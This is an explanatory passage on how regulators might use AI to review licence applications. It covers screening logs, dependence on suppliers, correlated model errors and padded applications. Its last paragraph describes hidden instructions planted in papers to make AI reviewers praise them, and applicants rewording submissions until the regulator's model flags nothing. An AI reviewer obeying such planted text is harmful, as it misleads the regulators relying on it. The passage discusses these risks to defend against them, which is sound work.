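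The researchers also knew the right answer because they had planted it. A regulator wouldn't know it, so a person would have to reproduce every serious finding before the agency refused a licence. Agents seem most useful for covering far more conversations than people could, while experts follow up the worrying ones.

Logs are probably where AI would save the most time. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million log entries, 100 of which show a violation. A tool catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so people have to look at about 10,100 entries. At five minutes each, that takes 840 hours, or a little over half a person-year. Reading all million entries would take about 56 person-years, so no regulator would do it. (These error rates are assumptions, and a developer that was hiding something would try to make them worse.)

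### Depending on a company the regulator oversees

An AI licensing body might use an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's licence application. The model could be biased towards its maker, and OpenAI could change or withdraw it. Confidentiality is a more immediate problem, because reviewers who used the model on other applications would be giving it the secrets of OpenAI's competitors. Similarly, one FDA reviewer said that Elsa, the agency's Anthropic-based AI tool, had no access to agency files, and that the FDA didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see them (NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*).

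A regulator can also lose an AI supplier for political reasons. In early 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and the health department told its staff they could no longer use Claude, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. Elsa had run on Claude but already offered Google's Gemini, so staff could switch (NOTUS). According to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026), inconsistencies between two models' analyses of the same application could expose the FDA's decision to a legal challenge.

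The regulator's best option is to run a model with published weights on its own computers. No supplier could then read the files, change the model halfway through a review or withdraw it. Such a model may be somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones, but reading and sorting files doesn't always require the strongest model. The regulator would still have to test it for bias, since some developers of these models might also need licences.

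### When both models make the same mistake

A reviewing model may miss the errors that the applicant's model made. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

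Suppose an applicant's AI checker leaves 100 errors in a document. If the regulator's model independently misses 10% of them, ten remain. If it shares the blind spots behind half of them, it misses those 50 and a tenth of the other 50, so 55 remain. This could soon matter for reactors, because a team working with the Energy Department plans to have one AI agent check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before companies submit them (Nuclear Engineering International).

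Buying a model from another company helps, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it isn't enough. The regulator also needs other kinds of checks, such as ordinary software that recalculates figures, reruns of the developer's tests, and people who read some sections without seeing the AI summary. It could also plant known errors in old applications and count how many its tools find. Reading without AI would also help reviewers keep skills that Athni fears they could lose.

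### Longer applications

Applicants have AI tools too. In a test for the Department of Energy (2026), a tool turned existing safety documents into a 208-page part of a reactor licence application in about a day. The department says a team would normally need four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert judged the result to be about what they would expect of a first draft.

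If AI makes writing this easy, companies may submit much more of it. If AI also halves the reading time per page but applications double in length, reading takes as long as before. If they triple in length, a 100-hour review takes 120 hours, even if no one checks the AI's output. A developer could also bury a bad test result in thousands of pages of accurate but unimportant material.

Page limits and standard forms would deal with most of this, especially if developers had to submit their test results as structured data. Hourly fees, like those the NRC charges, would also make long applications more expensive for applicants. AI could reduce the regulator's work if applicants used it to find gaps in their applications before submitting them, as Skadden advises drug companies to do.

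Applicants could also write for the regulator's AI tool instead of its staff. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Software can strip out hidden text, but a company that knows which model the regulator uses could keep rewording its application until that model flags no problems. The regulator could keep its prompts secret and change models periodically, but it would still need human reviewers to read the most important sections.
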